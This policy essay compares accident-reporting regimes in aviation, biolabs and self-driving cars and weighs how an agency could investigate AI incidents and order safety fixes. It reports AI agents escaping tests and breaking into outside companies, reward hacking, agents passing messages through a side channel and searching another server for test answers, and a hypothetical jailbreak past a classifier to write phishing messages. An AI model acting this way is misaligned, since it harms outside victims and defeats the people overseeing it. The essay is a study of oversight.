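In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the safety rules. After an accident, an airline must notify the NTSB immediately and give the aircraft's position, the weather and the damage, as far as it knows them. It must also report certain events even when nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight. NTSB investigators can examine flight and maintenance records and interview staff, but the NTSB can only recommend changes. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has 90 days to answer each recommendation and may refuse to adopt it.

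On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The NTSB concluded a year later that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning. In August 2010 Congress passed a law requiring airline co-pilots to hold the same type of certificate as captains. The FAA published the detailed rule in July 2013, almost four and a half years after the crash.

Ortega writes that this rule raised the minimum age for co-pilots to 23 and their minimum flight time from 190 hours to 1,500. However, pilots can start at 21 with a restricted certificate, which requires 750 hours for former military pilots and 1,000 for graduates of certain aviation degree programs. The old minimum of 190 hours applied only to graduates of approved flight schools, and other pilots needed 250.

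The 1,500-hour minimum also had little to do with the cause of the crash. Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours, and the NTSB had not recommended such a minimum. Another part of the rule added simulator training on stalls, which fits the NTSB's findings much better. US airlines had no crash on that scale until January 2025, but they changed so much else in those years that nobody can say how much the 1,500-hour minimum contributed to that record.

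The FAA can move faster when the remedy is obvious. In January 2002, four months after the 11 September attacks, it ordered airlines to reinforce their cockpit doors. Congress had allowed it to skip the usual public consultation.

### Biological laboratories

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) run one of the two systems that cover accidents in US laboratories. Laboratories that do genetic engineering with NIH funding must report incidents such as a spill in which an organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill. Ortega gives the deadline as 24 hours. The report must describe what happened and include a timeline.

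The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with certain dangerous organisms and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program and write its rules. Their inspectors may enter a laboratory without warning and read its records, so the agencies do not have to wait for a laboratory to report its own mistakes.

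Laboratory accidents in 2014 led indirectly to new federal policy. In June the CDC discovered that one of its laboratories might have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, because scientists had not properly killed the bacteria before sending them to other laboratories. The Department of Agriculture then had to inspect the CDC, its partner agency. In October the White House, citing recent accidents in federal laboratories, paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before funding them.

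The new procedure took three and a half years and would not have prevented the anthrax accident. Like the Colgan crash, the accident helped advance a reform that addressed a different danger. The same could easily happen after an AI incident, especially if lawmakers act before anyone has established the cause.

### Self-driving cars

Automated driving is the closest precedent for general-purpose AI, because the product is itself an AI system that its maker can update remotely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since June 2021 under a Standing General Order. It did not need a new law, because the motor vehicle safety statute already let it order companies to file reports, and NHTSA treats driving software as vehicle equipment. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest this approach for some AI risks. It works for cars because a safety agency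 already had jurisdiction over them, but no comparable federal agency has general jurisdiction over an AI office agent that breaks into a website.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) currently requires companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A company must report within five days if the crash killed somebody, sent somebody to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, but not cars that only assist a driver, the five-day deadline also applies when a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly, such as those likely to have caused more than $1,000 in damage.

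The five days start when the company has "notice", which includes an allegation, even an unverified one, in a news report or a customer's complaint. This avoids a weakness of New York's AI law, under which a company can delay its deadline by investigating slowly. The maximum penalties are much higher than in the state AI laws, at $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

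Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash, without waiting for the formal report. A very short deadline therefore justifies the burden on companies mainly when agency staff are ready to act on the report.

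The order currently names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It estimates that each report takes a company two hours to prepare, at a total cost of about $2.4 million a year. NHTSA analysts can screen three quarters of the reports in about 15 minutes per report, which adds up to roughly one person's working year. These figures suggest that an agency can handle thousands of incident reports if the form is simple and the rule for when to report is clear. But a crash is easier to recognise than an AI agent's attempt to get round a restriction, so a broad rule for AI incidents could lead to more disputes about what to report.

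NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company with many reports may therefore have dangerous software, a large fleet or better sensors for detecting crashes.

### From crash reports to recalls

Two cases at Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, show how NHTSA used the reports. In the first, NHTSA received three reports of vehicles hitting a Cruise car from behind after it braked hard. It opened an investigation in December 2022 and also asked other self-driving companies about hard braking. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), the company argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. In July 2024 NHTSA asked for a recall, and Cruise filed one for 1,194 vehicles the following month.

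By then Cruise had already fixed the software through a series of updates, so the recall mostly documented the fix. NHTSA's questions to other companies were more useful for safety across the industry, because they let the agency check whether those companies had the same problem.

The second case began on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. NHTSA opened an investigation two weeks later. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) attributes the investigation to two crash reports and public accounts of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

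Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covered 950 vehicles and described an update that would have kept the car still after the collision. The report came a month after the crash, far less time than any of the general rules in nuclear power or aviation took. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. No realistic amount of test driving on public roads would have reliably found such a rare fault, but once Cruise knew about it, it could search old driving data and run simulations to see when the fault would recur.

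NHTSA's investigation also included events the order does not cover. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision. An agency that requires companies to report only crashes can therefore still study near misses later, if it has the power to demand the records and the company has kept them.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise reported the San Francisco crash on time but did not mention the dragging. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise employees summarised the crash for NHTSA in a video call the next morning without describing the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems stopped the part with the dragging from playing. The written report that afternoon also left it out, although Cruise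 gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day.

A second report on 11 October also omitted the dragging. Cruise first described it in an update on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. NHTSA had the evidence all along, but an analyst who read only the reports would have thought the car hit the woman and stopped.

Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million. In November 2024 it also admitted providing a false record to influence the investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and ran a safety compliance programme. The $2 million total was small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and mattered less than the loss of Cruise's licence to carry passengers without human drivers, which California revoked, according to *NHTSA*, an Associated Press report (Chapman, 2024).

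The consent order also required Cruise to report its mileage, software updates, known traffic violations and safety benchmarks every 90 days for at least two years. The mileage figures would have supplied context that the general reporting system lacks, but Cruise had stopped operating by January 2025, so NHTSA learned little from them. An agency would gain more by collecting such data from every company without waiting for one to mislead it.

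### Quick fixes that did not hold

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, has shown that a company can quickly update software across its fleet without solving the problem. Its cars would stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December, states that every affected car had already received new software.

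In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that correction worked. The Machine Record, an online case registry, reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so the crash-reporting order would not have required the company to report those earlier events.

Waymo had similar trouble with closed freeway lanes. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo reported a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June and began updating them within days. In November it filed two more recalls, one of them again over closed freeway lanes. California had banned robotaxis from freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).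 The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

These recalls bind only Waymo, and NHTSA has not yet turned the incidents into a general rule on how self-driving cars must behave. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told all self-driving companies in July 2026 to correct a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. NHTSA also plans to define the skills a self-driving car must have and write tests for them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency will first ask for public comment and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, more than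 seven years after the first crash reports.

### Whether the investigator should also make the rules

The examples do not show that a single agency writes rules faster than two separate ones.

| Industry | Investigator | Rule-maker | Example | Time from event to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | NRC | NRC | Browns Ferry fire; fire safety rules | More than 5 years |
| Aviation | NTSB | FAA | Colgan crash; co-pilot requirements | Almost 4½ years |
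| Laboratories with dangerous organisms | CDC and Department of Agriculture | The same bodies, but the White House and health department acted here | Anthrax accident; funding reviews | 4 months to a pause, 3½ years to a new procedure |
| Self-driving cars | NHTSA | NHTSA | Cruise dragging; recall | 1 month for Cruise; no general rule yet |

The main advantage of separating the investigator from the regulator is that the investigator can blame the regulator. If an FAA rule contributed to a crash, the NTSB can say so without criticising its own work. The NRC investigates accidents at plants it regulates, so it would have to find fault with itself, which may be one reason why a presidential commission also investigated Three Mile Island. Separation may also make companies more willing to talk to investigators, since the NTSB cannot fine them. Aviation goes further and lets pilots report mistakes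 confidentially to NASA.

The disadvantage is that the investigator's advice can go unused or be passed over for an idea with more political support, as partly happened after the Colgan crash. A combined agency can also act more directly on its evidence. NHTSA could ask Cruise for a recall based on its own investigation, without first persuading another agency.

For AI, a separate investigator makes most sense if the regulator has approved safety plans or tested models itself, because the regulator's own judgement may have contributed to the incident. If the regulator has done neither, a single agency that both regulates and investigates would have less of a conflict of interest, and it would need fewer of the scarce experts who can examine a frontier model than two agencies would.

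### The argument that AI should copy these systems

Ortega argues that nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms provide good templates for AI. (Automated driving is not part of the comparison.) The argument has three premises:

1. Accidents or attacks in these industries can kill thousands of people within months.
2. Frontier AI will probably be able to do the same soon.
3. Industries that pose threats of similar size can use similar incident systems.

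The first premise holds only for worst cases. The deadliest aviation accident, a 1977 collision on Tenerife, killed 583 people, and Ortega's figure is in the thousands because it includes the attacks of 11 September. The nuclear figure comes from a 1975 estimate of up to 3,000 early deaths. For laboratories, Ortega cites an estimate that an escaped pathogen could kill tens of millions. The historical leak in the paper, a 1979 release of Soviet anthrax, killed 68 people.

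But these industries also use their incident systems to prevent accidents that are far smaller than catastrophes. The NTSB mostly investigates such accidents, and reports of self-driving car crashes are useful even though a single car could never kill thousands. So the case for AI incident reporting doesn't depend entirely on the first two premises, although a threat to thousands of lives would justify more intrusive powers.

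The second premise was a forecast in March 2025 and still is. Ortega wrote that public AI systems did not appear to pose much danger, but pointed to rapid progress, including OpenAI's decision to raise its own risk rating from low to medium within months. That change is weak evidence about mass deaths. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence, at least for loss of control, because agents attacked real companies without being instructed to, though no one died. An agency still has good reason to prepare before the forecast comes true, since it can't build an investigation team in the week after a disaster.

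The third premise is the weakest, because similar stakes do not imply similar causes. Engineers designed a reactor's cooling system and know which valves matter, so the NRC can list the failures that plants must report. AI agents do things that nobody designed them to do, such as searching somebody else's server for the answers to a test, so a list of reportable AI failures will have more gaps. An investigator may also find several explanations that fit the same transcript.

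The three industries differ from one another as well as from AI. A pilot's mistake in a stall has little in common with a spill of bacteria, yet both industries require prompt notice, a search for the cause and a way to change practice elsewhere. This supports using the same broad steps for AI, but it doesn't justify copying particular deadlines or triggers, such as the 24-hour notice that Ortega proposes. NHTSA abandoned its one-day deadline for serious crashes after finding that it brought little benefit.

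The comparison would be stronger if Ortega showed that these systems reduced accidents, and by how much, as well as that the three industries have them. The government also already had strong control over all three industries. A nuclear plant needs a licence and an airline needs a certificate, so their regulators can stop them from operating. US law does not require a licence to train a frontier model. Cars are a closer match, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly intervenes after something has gone wrong.

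AI also changes faster than these other industries. A developer may replace its best model several times in the five years that the NRC took to write its fire rules, so a rule about one model's weakness could be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Rules about working practices would last longer. For example, a requirement to send all of an agent's internet traffic through a monitored gateway would still make sense for the next model, but a requirement to read the agent's written reasoning would become less useful if future models reason in ways that people can't follow.

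In the older industries, the government can also respond to an accident faster than it can write a rule. The NRC sent instructions to similar plants within days of Three Mile Island, and the White House paused research funding within four months of the anthrax accident. An AI agency could likewise issue a temporary instruction first and a permanent rule once investigators understand the cause. It would need the power to impose both on developers.

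AI has an advantage over aircraft and reactors because a provider can correct a model on its own servers for all its customers at once. But a faulty update also reaches every customer at once, and Waymo's repeated recalls show that a quick correction still needs checking, preferably by somebody other than the company that made it. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers, so in that case an agency would have to rely on warning users and potential victims.

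## Giving an agency power to change AI developers' safety procedures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make every nuclear plant change a procedure, because no plant may run without a licence from the commission. No US agency has comparable control over AI developers, and the EU's AI Office has had some control over them only since August 2026. Governments can also influence developers by weaker means, the weakest of which is publishing what went wrong without requiring companies to read it.

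| Route, from weakest to strongest | Who holds it | Use after an AI incident, by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published lessons | California's Office of Emergency Services | None; annual reports begin in 2027 |
| Voluntary guidance | NIST, sometimes with NSA and CISA | Guidance of October 2026 |
| Agreed standards | The AI Office and signatories of the EU code; the White House and six companies | No known revision of the EU code; US deadlines set but not yet reached |
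| Order to one provider | The AI Office | Requests for information, but no known corrective order |
| Order to all providers | Nobody by law | The White House's demand of October 2026, which has no clear legal force |

### Published lessons

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to report each year to the Legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The office must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

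Other developers will probably learn little from these reports. Suppose the office reviews two incidents in 2027 and reports that one involved stolen weights and the other a loss of control. An engineer at another company couldn't tell from this which safeguard failed. More detail would help, but so few companies train frontier models that it could also reveal which one had the incident. Developers may also learn about incidents late, since one from February 2027 might not appear until the 2028 report.

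The reports may be more useful to legislators. If the first report is nearly empty after a year of well-known break-ins, they will have good evidence that the reporting threshold is too high.

### Voluntary guidance

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the clearest case so far of US agencies turning AI incidents into advice. Several of its practices correspond to problems at OpenAI that summer. OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another in a software service, and the agencies advise companies to limit communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI had also resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of that service, and in Practice 7 the agencies advise companies to verify and strengthen containment before agents go back to work.

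The three agencies published this advice 87 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, which is quick by the standards of older industries. They have no power to check whether anyone follows it.

NIST's other work on incidents is moving more slowly. NIST (2025) finalised the current version of Special Publication 800-61, its standard guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, in April of that year. The federal AI Action Plan then told NIST to make sure incident-response standards cover AI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, describes two planned pieces of work. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems, such as model theft. The other would recommend how to respond when AI malfunctions or people misuse it, especially if national security or public safety is at risk.

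The break-ins of 2026 belong mainly to the second piece of work. The slides list reward hacking as an example of a malfunction, and OpenAI later found reward hacking in the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the second piece seems to be less advanced. NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report (IR) 8621, on 2 November. NIST says its future work includes updating SP 800-61, while for model developers it will explore "new resources to support incident readiness". IR 8621 records what participants thought in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so it is a basis for future guidance and places no demands on companies yet.

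### Standards that companies agree to

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but when the AI Office judges whether a company that signed it complies with the AI Act, it can hold the company to the code's specific commitments. The Act directs the office to encourage and facilitate the review of such codes as appropriate. A revision after the Hugging Face break-in could add a commitment to monitor risky tests while they run. The office does not appear to have made such a revision by early December 2026, and a new commitment would not bind Meta, which refused to sign the code.

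In the United States, the White House has got AI companies to agree to deadlines rather than detailed standards. The Accord of September 2026 contained four commitments but no deadlines. On 3 December the Super Intelligence Force met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies agreed to do.

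By 31 December 2026, each company will:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance with the Accord.

The controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That description fits the 2026 break-ins well, so the agreement at least targets the right problem.

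The deadlines are easy to meet. A company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive the first audit in 2028 without missing a deadline. The published wording also doesn't specify whether the six companies will share one minimum standard. If each writes its own, one company might monitor every risky test live while another reads a sample of transcripts once a month, and both could say they had met the January deadline.

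The pledges remain voluntary, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance. They could still be useful later if an agency had the power to ask for checks on specific fixes, because an auditor who already knows a company's systems could quickly check whether it has corrected a particular fault.

### Orders to one provider

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

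Article 93 of the EU AI Act comes closer than any other existing law to giving an agency power to change a developer's safety practice. Under it, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only if it has evaluated the model under Article 92 and found "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". Before requiring any of these measures, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to make changes during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

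This procedure protects companies from orders based on a hunch, but it makes any order depend on the evaluation. The unit that does the evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

So far the office has used the mildest of these powers. It sent formal requests for information in August, and the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. No corrective order appears to have followed. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, called on the office to use its powers more actively. He also complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, although EU officials say OpenAI told them first.

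National authorities will be able to order corrective measures for high-risk systems, but many countries are behind schedule. The deadline for telling the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact was August 2025, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026.

No US agency has a power like the one in Article 93 over frontier developers. A court can order a single company to change its practices, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI might end in such an order, but the case could take years and the order would bind only OpenAI.

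### Orders to every provider

In October 2026, the White House demanded that all AI companies report incidents and add safeguards, which was the closest the United States came to a general order. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls it a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers. The White House told companies to prevent similar failures but did not specify how, and the demand was probably not binding.

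Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes giving an agency the legal power that the task force lacked. Once an incident is under control, the agency would have two kinds of authority.

The first is an *intelligence-gathering authority*, which lets the agency investigate the cause. The agency could demand the provider's documents, including the national security case written before release. It could also run the AI system and get some access to the model's internal workings. Ortega acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably explain a model's output from its internals. This access is meant to speed up an investigation in which the agency mainly tries different inputs and observes the results.

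The second is a *security-strengthening authority*. After a root-cause analysis, the agency could "recommend" changes to safety and security procedures that "all relevant AI providers" would be legally required to make. The requirement could apply to providers that had no incident but might have the same weakness. Both powers would be optional, so the agency could decide not to investigate, or investigate and require no changes.

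Ortega says the changes should be proportionate to the threat, but leaves how to judge proportionality to later research. The paper also sets aside when an agency should issue an order and whether it would have the technical skill to investigate. The proposal includes no right of appeal and no expiry date. These omissions are reasonable in a first sketch, but most of the disagreement about such a power concerns these points.

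### A phishing attack on an electricity grid

Ortega illustrates the two powers with a hypothetical example. A provider discovers that someone has used its AI system to prepare *spear-phishing* messages, which are deceptive messages tailored to particular people, to send to employees of an electricity grid, presumably to cut off the electricity. In its national security case, the provider had acknowledged that the system could help with a cyberattack but claimed that its safeguards would resist jailbreaks. The discovery weakens this claim, so the provider has an incident to report.

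Six hours after the discovery, the provider calls the agency's emergency line. It describes the attack, shares what it knows about the attacker and says it has blocked their access. The agency then handles containment outside the company. It warns the grid's operators, checks that the attack has not happened yet, helps protect employees from further messages and gives the attacker's details to the police.

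The investigation starts 20 days after the report, when the danger has passed. The agency gets a complete record of what the attacker typed and how the system responded, including the model's written reasoning. It finds that the attacker used a new jailbreak to get past the provider's classifier, a small model that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. The investigators change one part of the attacker's input at a time to work out which parts defeated the classifier.

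The agency then issues two orders. One concerns the national security cases. The provider had never tested how well its system could write phishing messages, because nobody there had foreseen this use. The agency orders the provider, and every other provider that doesn't test for phishing, to add the threat to its case.

The other order requires AI providers to run a set of test tasks before they release a system, to check for similar vulnerabilities. The agency makes these tasks by generating new inputs that would also have got past the classifier.

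An agency might be useful even when a provider behaves perfectly. In the example, the provider could not know which competitors had also failed to test for phishing, and it had no authority to require them to do so.

The orders also leave some gaps. The second order applies to tests before release, so a vulnerable system already on the market could stay there until the provider replaced it. The order sets no pass mark, so it is unclear what a provider must do if its system fails a tenth of the tasks. Providers that have the tasks in advance can train their classifiers to block those inputs without getting better at blocking similar ones. The agency could reduce this problem by giving out half the tasks and keeping the rest secret for spot checks. Ortega concludes that the orders prevent similar attacks, but an attacker could still find another jailbreak or run a published model that has no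 classifier.

### The argument for binding orders

Ortega mostly defends the power by comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. The case can also be made directly, without relying on those precedents. It needs four premises:

1. A safeguard that fails at one provider is likely to fail at others.
2. Companies will not correct such failures, or share what they learn, well enough by themselves.
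3. An agency can identify the right correction.
4. An order changes practice sooner than advice does.

The case for letting an agency order safety changes at every AI provider assumes that providers have some failures in common. Otherwise, an order to the provider that had the incident would be enough. It also assumes that companies don't already share and correct their failures, and that orders work faster than advice. An agency that picks the wrong correction could make every provider less safe at once.

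### Similar failures in different systems

There is strong evidence that different companies' models fail in similar ways. Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from tests.

But the same kind of failure can have different causes. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through unknown flaws in a software service, whereas Anthropic's first three break-ins happened because a misunderstanding with a contractor had left a connection open. An order to repair software services like OpenAI's would not have prevented those break-ins.

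Both companies monitored their tests poorly. An order to monitor such tests live and stop any agent that reaches an outside system would have suited both, while letting each choose its own software.

The agency can order a result and let providers decide how to achieve it, which is the best reply to the objection that it would impose one correction on very different systems. In the grid case, it could require each provider to show that its safeguards stop a certain share of the test attacks, without requiring a particular classifier.

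Even such an order can have large side effects. Suppose a provider's customers ask it to write 10 million emails a day, and 100 of these requests are for phishing. To meet the agency's standard, the provider installs a stricter filter that catches 90% of the phishing requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. The filter would stop 90 phishing messages and about 100,000 ordinary emails a day. Blocking that many ordinary emails might be worth it for messages aimed at a power grid but not for every email, so the agency would need to know how people use each system before it set the standard.

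### What companies do without an order

The events of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether companies voluntarily correct failures they share. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own tests without any agency telling it to, and Anthropic found three more break-ins. Companies can therefore change their practices quickly when they take a competitor's published lessons seriously.

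However, Anthropic's model was still submitting visa applications in August, while the company was tightening its tests against escapes. A company that responds to another company's incident tends to fix the specific problem it has read about.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also agreed to exchange information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Future of Life Institute. When the institute wrote about the agreement in 2025, it was unclear how members were using it. The threats category covers outsiders who gain access to a model or manipulate it, and does not obviously include an agent that breaks out by itself. GovAI reports that European rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

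Expense and delay are probably the main obstacles to companies changing their safety procedures voluntarily. A company will readily close an open internet connection, because this takes little money or work and protects it from embarrassment. But a company that pauses a large training run until its monitoring works risks falling behind competitors that don't pause. An order to all providers would put the same burden on those competitors. The case for orders is therefore strongest where a correction is expensive or slow and mainly protects people outside the company, and weak where companies would make the change anyway.

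### Staff, independence and political pressure

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the division of NIST that helped write the October guidance, would be the natural choice of US body to investigate frontier models, but it has a small budget and no permanent director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, reported that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISSI.

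CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

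Both could be true, but if the centre could also issue orders, more influence would make its lack of independence a bigger problem. An administration might use orders against a company it disliked, for example by demanding a costly test that delays a new model. It might also stop an order that would delay a favoured company. This is harder to detect, because nobody can appeal against an order that an agency never issued. If the centre also keeps its findings secret, outsiders may never learn that its staff wanted to act.

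An agency's lack of skill is easier to fix than a lack of independence. The agency can hire outside evaluators, as the AI Act allows the Commission to do, and it can make the provider run most of the experiments. Ortega expects providers to help with investigations because they know their own systems best. The agency still needs enough experts of its own to notice when a provider has run the wrong experiment or drawn a conclusion that favors itself.

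OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. This suggests at least one developer would prefer a competent examiner to a weak one, although OpenAI may also expect a well-funded federal centre to make separate state rules less likely.

### Speed and rules that go out of date

An agency can often publish advice sooner than it can issue an order, because a binding rule usually needs a legal basis, a public consultation and a defence in court. Once an order is issued, however, every provider has to comply by the same date. The October guidance was published in less than three months, but a company could ignore it for years. An order that took six months to prepare and gave companies one month to comply would change practice at every company within seven months.

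An agency that hurries may also act on the wrong cause. Anthropic revised its July explanation of its break-ins within about a month. An order based on the first version would have required companies to check their network connections, a sensible but incomplete measure.

Even a correct order may soon become outdated. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to "continue to reshape the details" of their advice. They can revise a voluntary document at any time, but an agency may need months to change a binding rule, and companies must follow the old one in the meantime. In the grid case, the tests are based on one classifier's weaknesses. Two years later, providers might be using a different kind of safeguard but still spending staff time on tests that are no longer useful.

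Temporary instructions, like those that followed Three Mile Island, would reduce both problems. An AI agency could order providers to disconnect a certain type of test from the internet within days, then replace that order with a more precise one once it knows the cause.

### Repair plans as a middle course

GovAI recommends something between advice and Ortega's orders. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures that an incident revealed, so no agency would have to design the fixes for them. Somebody would make sure that the developers carried out the changes, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

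Under such a system, the provider in the grid case could give the agency a plan, with dates, for testing its AI system's phishing ability and improving the classifier. Three months later, an auditor would check that the provider had done this and that the original jailbreak no longer worked. The agency would send the other providers a description of the weakness, without the jailbreak itself. Each would have to answer within a set time, say 60 days, whether it has the same weakness and how it will respond. This duty resembles the Department of Transportation's duty to answer the NTSB's recommendations.

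This approach handles differences between systems well. A provider with a better classifier only has to show that the jailbreak fails. The agency also needs less expertise, because checking a correction is usually easier than devising one. The political risk is smaller too, because the agency has fewer chances to dictate how a company builds its products.

A duty to make a plan doesn't ensure that the plan is strong enough. If a provider answers that its existing safeguards are adequate and the agency disagrees, the agency could publish the disagreement, which might be enough to persuade a company that sells to hospitals and banks. For a serious danger, the agency would need the power to reject the plan and order something stronger. The EU already has such a system for a single provider, because the Commission can make a provider's own commitments binding and can order measures if they fall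 short. It doesn't require other providers to respond to what was learned from the incident.

Repair plans should therefore be the normal response to a serious incident. The agency should issue a binding order to all providers only when a company's refusal would put outsiders at serious risk. Ortega's proposal is compatible with this, since it lets the agency decide whether to order anything. Unlike that proposal, repair plans would give the provider the first chance to choose the remedy.

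### Limits that would make the power safer

Three legal limits would answer different objections to binding orders.

*Proportionality* means that the burden of an order must fit the danger. It is the main protection against imposing the same correction on different systems. The agency would have to show that each type of provider covered by the order has the weakness, and accept any other method that works equally well. A company whose agents have no connection to the outside world could then be exempt from an order about internet access. The agency would also have to take into account the 100,000 blocked emails before setting a standard for phishing filters.

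A right of appeal protects companies against the agency's technical mistakes and openly political orders. It works only if the agency has to give written reasons, because a court can't review an unexplained decision. An appeal can delay an urgent measure for months, so the order should stay in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. When the agency improperly fails to issue an order, a better remedy is to require it to publish its findings within a fixed time, with dangerous details removed.

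*Expiry* dates would remove rules that have gone out of date. An emergency order might lapse after 90 days unless the agency renewed it based on a completed root-cause analysis. In Anthropic's case, that would have left enough time for the fuller explanation of late August. A lasting rule might lapse after two years unless the agency showed that the rule still helped. A useful rule might disappear because a busy agency forgot to renew it, but the renewal process could be short if nothing had changed.

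These limits add work without easing the shortage of staff. Staff have to compare providers' systems, write the reasons for orders, defend them in court and review old orders. With $10 million a year and no permanent director, CAISSI could perhaps follow up repair plans for a few serious incidents a year. It would struggle to win a contested case against a company that employs most of the people who understand the model.

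## Candid reports, confidentiality and legal liability

An agency can spread the lesson of an incident only if it gets an honest account of the cause, but others can use that account against the company that writes it. Hoefer points out that incident reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. Suppose that, in the freight case, an engineer had warned in March that training was rewarding the agent for finishing tasks by any means. Other providers could learn from this which internal warnings to take seriously. But if the warehouse firm sued for negligence, it would generally have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and the March warning would be good evidence. A prosecutor could also use the warning to show that the provider knew of the danger. An attacker would be more interested in the old password and the login page that accepted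 it.

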